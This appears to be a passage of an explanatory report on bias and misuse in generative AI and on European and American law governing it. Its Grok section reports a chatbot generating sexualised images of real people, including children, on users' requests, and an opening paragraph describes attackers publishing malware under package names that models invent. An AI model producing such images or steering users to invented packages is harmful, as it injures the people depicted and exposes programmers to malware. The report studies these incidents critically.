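An attacker can also exploit a model's errors without changing the model, for example by publishing malware under a software package name that models often invent. The attack is deliberate even though the model's error is not. A link between that error and the training data is plausible but unproven.

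Alt and colleagues class this as misuse, although the attacker may ask the model only ordinary programming questions and the victim is a programmer who uses it properly. Neither makes a request that a filter could recognise as harmful. Reducing the error and removing the malware from the registry would both help.

Someone could exploit a social bias in the same way. An employer who knows that a screening tool gives lower scores to speakers of a dialect might buy it for that reason. The employer would then be discriminating on purpose, using a bias the tool inherited from its training data.

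### The sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Grok produced images of undressed people and of children in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), the group analysed a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images Grok had posted publicly.

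At that rate, the sample contained only about 100 sexualised images of children. Sampling error would put the total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, before any mistakes in classification. The category was also broad, and The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that it included people in underwear or swimwear. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, goes further than the estimate by calling the 23,000 a minimum and describing them all as child sexual abuse material.

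Someone who uploads a photograph and asks Grok to undress the person intends the result. But the group did not examine the prompts or determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so its figures cannot be used to tell whether Grok also sexualised people in response to innocent requests, as OpenAI found that DALL-E 3 sometimes did. If Grok did, it might have inherited the tendency from its training data.

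Grok's ability to depict naked bodies must come largely from its training. Vergnolle mentions accusations that the training data included child abuse images. If the accusations are true, the model inherited part of its ability from the abuse of real children. But NIST notes that models trained on "clean" data can also produce such images, so cleaning the data might not have prevented the incident.

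Vergnolle argues that Grok lacked safeguards because its developer chose to remove them or not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. According to internal documents cited in the same article, the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. X's three annual risk reports did not mention Grok as a potential risk.

X emphasised the role of users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the company's warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. According to The Daily Aus, Musk had at first reposted generated images of people in bikinis, including one of himself.

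Controls on requests are a suitable remedy here because many of the requests were themselves the problem. Particle.news reports that X limited the image feature to paying users on 8–9 January and added technical blocks days later. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, began investigating that month and was still publishing updates on the case in October (Ofcom, 2026).

Users chose the individual victims, but NIST states that intimate images made without consent disproportionately affect women and sexual minorities. Deliberate misuse can therefore harm groups unequally even if the model treats everyone alike.

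### When a developer knows about the bias

One objection to calling inherited bias unintended is that a company bears some responsibility if it knows about a skew and releases the model anyway. Researchers have warned about inherited bias for years, and developers now measure it themselves. OpenAI, for example, released DALL-E 3 with only a partial correction for a skew it had measured.

Slattery and colleagues' definitions support this objection. They call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. A skew that appears in a developer's own test results is hard to call unexpected.

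A developer may expect a model's inherited bias to cause harm without aiming at that harm. The developer of a hiring tool would lose nothing if the tool turned out fairer than expected, and would probably advertise the result, whereas a scam fails if nobody loses money. The two also respond to different pressures, since fear of getting caught can deter a scammer, while a developer needs a reason to pay for testing and repairs.

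Weidinger and colleagues count product developers as malicious only when they try to cause harm. If expecting harm were enough, nearly all inherited bias would now count as intentional, because every developer has been warned about web data, and the category would no longer distinguish careless companies from criminals.

This reply supports the distinction between bias and misuse, but it does not excuse the developer. A landlord who knows that a staircase is rotten is responsible if a tenant falls, even if the landlord never wanted that to happen. A landlord who refuses to inspect the stairs is also to blame. Similarly, a developer that never tests for a bias already documented in similar models cannot claim to be surprised by it.

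Releasing a biased model is not enough by itself to justify blame, since every model is skewed relative to some reference distribution. The seriousness of the harm, the cost of reducing it, and the developer's honesty with customers matter more. If an internal audit finds a two-point gap in a hiring tool, a developer that hides the figure denies employers the chance to compensate for it or choose another product. If the developer publishes the figure, an employer who knows about the gap and relies on the tool anyway shares the responsibility.

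The reply fails if the harm is part of a product's appeal. If Vergnolle is right about why Grok lacked safeguards, the company would have lost some of the attention it wanted by preventing the sexualised images. It would then be more like the users who requested them than like a developer who would welcome a fairer model. Warning those users would not remove the company's responsibility, because the company and a user can both be to blame for the same image.

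## What European and American rules require

A developer that knowingly leaves a bias in a product may be to blame, but whether it has a legal duty to fix the bias depends on where it sells the product and what customers use it for. European Union law requires companies to look for bias in certain systems, although that duty does not apply yet. The US federal government has no comparable rule for private companies. Its main rule on bias in language models covers only the models that federal agencies buy, and it treats some deliberate corrections as a form of bias.

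### The European duty to examine data

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its most detailed bias rules for "high-risk" systems. Such systems include tools for hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot or image generator is not high-risk merely because its output is biased.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce the biases they find.

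The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. This means choosing a reference distribution, which for a Danish hiring tool would be Danish job applicants rather than the web or an equal share for every group.

Article 10 does not fit generative models well. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model usually cannot inspect the training corpus. If it develops the tool without training a model, Article 10 covers only its testing data. The language model's developer has no Article 10 duty unless it also provides a high-risk system. The web corpus, where much of the bias probably originates, could therefore go unexamined. Regulators might read the article more broadly, but they have not yet had to apply it.

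### Permission to use sensitive data

Testing a tool for ethnic bias usually requires data on people's ethnicity, which European data protection law normally forbids companies to process. The same rule covers other "special categories" of data, including religion, health and sexual orientation. It doesn't cover sex or age, so testing for gender bias is legally easier than testing for racial bias.

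The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened an existing exception. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this to companies that use those systems, and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. They must meet six conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
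- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the company applies up-to-date security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but lawmakers restored the test of "strict necessity", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In January, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended keeping that test, the National Law Review reports. An audit that swaps names on invented résumés doesn't need any real person's ethnicity, so a company would struggle to justify using such data for it. The company would have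 a better case for the exception if it were measuring how a tool has treated actual applicants.

The ban on sharing could hinder outside audits, because a company could not simply send the data to an independent laboratory. After deleting the data, a company that updates its model may need to collect the same information again. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a is only a permission and explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias.

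### The dates now in force

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start. The EU says it postponed those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
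| Same duties for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Article 10 for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data (Article 4a) | None | 27 July 2026 |

Companies can legally use sensitive data to test hiring tools 16 months before they must examine those tools for bias. The European Union intended this gap to give providers time to prepare.

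A company that puts a hiring system on the market before December 2027 can generally keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Makers of systems based on language models change them often, so this exemption may not last long.

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, calls it misleading to say only that the EU delayed the AI Act. The same regulation added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026, one on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

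### General-purpose models and their training summaries

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

*Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the technical documentation to describe, among other things, "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable". This requirement does not oblige providers to find or fix biases. They must show the documentation to the authorities on request but do not have to publish it. Most developers of free, open-source models are exempt from producing this documentation, though they must still publish the training summary.

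Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic" risks. The Act's definition of these risks includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, which could cover discrimination. However, bias is not among the four risks that the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, singles out for every signatory to assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

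The public summary is the only one of these documents that must be available to everyone. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official six-page template. It covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data, as well as how the provider dealt with copyright restrictions and illegal content. The summary's main purpose is to help people enforce rights such as copyright and data protection, so it is a poor guide to which groups the data favour.

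By 12 January 2026, an exhaustive search had found only five summaries. The number has grown since enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the study, now lists 80 on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page. The page also lists 46 models that the lab believes should have a summary but do not, including the image generators FLUX.2 and Imagen 4 Fast.

The group grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets a C and a D+. These are the researchers' own grades, and a poor grade does not prove that a company broke the law.

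Some of the omissions make bias harder to study. The AI Accountability Lab reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most providers name Common Crawl as a source without stating which version they used, and that none had listed the websites it crawled. Without those details, outsiders cannot count how often "engineer" appears beside pictures of men in a company's corpus, as Girrbach and colleagues did for LAION-400M.

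Breaking the rules on general-purpose models can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The Commission will not audit the training content itself, but it can respond to complaints and to alerts from a panel of independent experts.

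### Scraping, accuracy and erasure

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects people whose data enter a corpus. It has no general exemption for information that anyone can read online. A developer that scrapes personal data needs a legal basis, and most rely on "legitimate interests". The interest must be lawful and specific, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

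The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, applied these rules to AI in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The Board accepts that legitimate interests can justify training, but each case must be assessed separately. One factor is whether people could reasonably have expected the use. Someone who put a résumé online in 2015 to find work, like those whose résumés ended up in CommonPool, would hardly have expected it to be used to train an image model. Developers can strengthen their case by leaving out risky sources, not crawling websites that object and letting people opt out.

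The Board also considered whether a finished model still contains personal data. A developer can call a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Tests that look only for word-for-word copying probably do not establish this.

If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can impose a fine, order the deletion of part of the dataset or, in a serious case, of the model itself. A company that uses another developer's model should check how that developer obtained the data. But if the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the developer scraped the data illegally.

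The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and gives people rights to correction and erasure. These rules are not easy to apply to a finished model, because the developer may be able to block a false statement but not remove its source. The still-pending complaint about ChatGPT's false murder story centers on whether blocking satisfies the law.

People also have to know that a dataset includes them before they can object. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found pictures from their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked to have them removed. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

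The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state privacy laws typically exempt "publicly available" information. Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption is too broad, since a person may not know that someone else has posted their details.

### American purchasing rules

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order states that the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work, but should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user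 asks for them or can readily see them.

The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main threat to accuracy. It defines DEI to include the "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and cites the 2024 Gemini incident as an example, without naming Google. Yet it defines a language model as one that produces natural-language responses, so agencies do not automatically have to apply the principles to image generators.

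The word "intentionally" also makes the neutrality principle a poor fit for inherited bias, because a developer encodes something on purpose when it corrects a model's skew but not when it leaves the skew alone. The truth-seeking principle isn't limited to intentional acts, so an agency could in theory use it to object to a model that gives false answers because of a stereotype in its training data.

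The Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance on 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, resources for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for other information, such as the hidden instructions given to the model and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor must then pay to remove the model.

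Vendors can largely comply through disclosure. A company that secretly adds ethnicities to users' prompts would be at risk, but showing users the added words would give it a better defence. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Unless the office extends it, the guidance expires on 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 10 begins to apply to hiring tools.

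### The retreat from disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a significant disadvantage, regardless of intent. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, but it can still lose if it refuses to adopt an equally useful alternative that disadvantages the group less.

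Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of applicants with unbroken careers for interviews, but only 10% of those with a career gap. Suppose also that 40% of the women have a gap, compared with 10% of the men.

| Group | Share with a gap | Calculation | Interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% | 22% |
| Men | 10% | 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% | 28% |

The ratio is 22/28, or 0.79, just below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. An audit that changed the name on each résumé would find nothing wrong, because the tool treats a woman and a man with the same résumé identically. Disparate impact doesn't require intent, so it suits inherited bias better than any other part of American discrimination law.

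An executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, aims to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directs federal agencies to give such cases low priority. According to the order, the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever results differ, which pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. Employers do have that incentive, but unequal results alone do not decide a case, because an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity.

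Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute. Individuals can still sue over it, as applicants are doing in the Workday case, but they can now expect much less help from the federal government. Suing alone is difficult when rejected applicants cannot see how the software treated everyone else.

### Colorado's law

Colorado came closest to imposing a general European-style duty. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It would also have required annual impact assessments and risk management programmes, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes.

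The Colorado AI Act never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to wider worries about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's own delay. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Colorado laws, told CBS News (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive".

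Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology used in consequential decisions about people. It still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, but DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it drops the duty to prevent discrimination. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the campaign group EPIC also objects to the loss of risk management programmes.

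Companies are still liable under the state's older discrimination laws. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the new law divides that liability between developers and users by their relative fault. The 2024 Act would have protected rejected applicants better in one important respect. Its duty of care would have made companies look for bias before it did harm, whereas liability requires somebody to discover and prove the bias afterwards.

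New York City requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

### Is correction a distortion?

The European Union calls finding and correcting bias a "substantial public interest" because doing so protects people from harms such as discrimination. It gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits, where bias could deny some groups services they are entitled to. The case for a legal duty is strong here because neither applicants nor officials would notice a small bias in ordinary use.

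The American argument is that correcting bias replaces what is true with what somebody prefers. A December 2025 executive order on state AI laws applied this argument to Colorado, warning that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results. Badly designed corrections can do this. When Wan and colleagues tested a diversity instruction on historical pictures, it made the pictures less accurate, but the loss of accuracy disappeared when the system first checked who had taken part in the event.

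A model left uncorrected can also be inaccurate. *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI* (Xiang, 2024), a legal essay by Sony's head of AI ethics, cites a Bloomberg analysis of generated pictures in which women made up 3% of the judges, compared with 34% of real American judges. By the order's own standard of accuracy, that skew needs correcting. Xiang also points out that a model trained on every image in the world would still learn society's inequalities, so some disputes remain even when the facts are clear. For example, a standard of accuracy cannot settle whether the reference distribution for pictures of imaginary judges should be 34% women or 50%.

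For hiring, the objection depends on what the developer corrects. If a tool scores identical résumés differently because of the name, removing that difference makes its scores more accurate. The effect of ignoring career gaps is harder to assess. Accuracy doesn't suffer if people with gaps do the job just as well as others. If they do it less well on average, the tool becomes less accurate, and somebody must decide whether the fairer result is worth it.

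### Selling the same model in both markets

The European and American rules are mostly compatible. A developer can both publish a training summary in Europe and give an acceptable-use policy to an American agency. No American rule forbids a company from testing for bias, and the federal guidance lets agencies request the results.

The two sets of rules conflict over corrections for unequal results. EU law prohibits "indirect discrimination", which closely resembles disparate impact, and Article 10 covers biases likely to lead to it. Suppose a developer sells the hiring tool described above in both markets. The developer may have to reduce the tool's penalty for career gaps for European employers, unless the penalty is objectively justified. An American agency that buys the same model may ask for "any modifications" made to comply with another government's rules. A federal official can then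 examine the change, which the developer documented as compliance with EU law, as a possible ideological judgement.

The guidance does not make such a change illegal, and a developer could argue that ignoring an irrelevant career gap is neutral. Still, the developer faces uncertainty whether or not it makes the change. A federal buyer might see the change as an attempt to favour women, while a rejected American applicant could sue a private employer that uses the uncorrected version. State laws also count as rules of another government, so a federal agency could ask the same question about a change made to comply with Illinois law.

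The developer could sell separate versions, which is fairly easy if the correction is an instruction or an adjustable setting, but expensive if it required retraining. It could also sell one corrected version everywhere and disclose the change. Disclosure seems safer than concealment under the American rules, which are strictest about judgements that users cannot see.

European and American rules also differ on how far the developer may go in correcting bias. American employment law forbids adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. Adding points only to women's scores would break this rule, but dropping the career-gap penalty for everyone would not.

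### Stereotypes with no identifiable victim

European and American law both deal best with bias that harms a particular person. A rejected applicant has lost a possible job, and a man whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer can point to the sentence about him. A picture of an imaginary judge has no such victim. A woman who sees a hundred pictures of male judges cannot show that any one of them wronged her, or that she would have become a judge without them.

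| Output | European rules | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| A tool gives women fewer interviews | Equality law now, Article 10 from December 2027 | Private lawsuits and some state laws |
| A chatbot invents a crime by a real person | Rights to accuracy and erasure | Possibly a defamation claim |
| A search answer presents a nationality as dangerous | Risk assessments by the largest services | No specific duty |
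| A generator draws almost no female judges | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Stories repeatedly make rich characters Jewish | No specific duty | No specific duty |

Europe has partial remedies. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The European Union confirmed in the Omnibus that these assessments are the starting point when a company builds AI into one of these services. Google's answers about being alone with an Algerian could therefore fall under that law, but a separate story-writing tool with fewer users would not.

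European courts have also accepted discrimination claims without a known victim. In the 2008 Feryn case, the director of a Belgian company had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was direct discrimination, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. But the statement came from an employer and could discourage people from applying for jobs, while a stereotype in a generated story has no such link to a decision.

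The new ban on sexual images regulates outputs directly. A provider can break the ban without intending to produce such images, if they are a foreseeable result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The same approach could in principle apply to stereotypes, many of which developers can foresee. However, the ban on images made without consent protects only identifiable people.

American law offers even less protection against representational harm. Xiang finds no direct protection in US discrimination law, which concerns areas such as employment and housing. A rule against stereotyped pictures or stories would also face serious First Amendment objections. Colorado's new law does not fill the gap because it applies only to consequential decisions.

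In practice, correcting bias falls to users or to companies acting voluntarily. Users can name a gender or ethnicity in the prompt, but this may bring in other stereotypes. When Xiang changed the prompt "judge" to "East Asian female judge", the picture also gained what looked like sliding doors and a bamboo-like plant, and the stern expression became a smile. Companies can choose the cheapest remedy. After Google's photo software labelled two Black people as gorillas in 2015, Google stopped it from labelling such animals, and Xiang reports that the block was still in place eight years later.

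A law could address these harms without waiting for a victim to come forward by requiring developers to publish aggregate figures on their models' output, such as the share of women among 1,000 generated pictures for each of 50 jobs. The law would not have to set a target, and it would avoid much of the dispute over truth and ideology. Neither Europe nor the United States has such a rule. The European training summary covers a model's training data but not its output, and the American guidance does not require agencies that obtain a vendor's bias tests to publish them.
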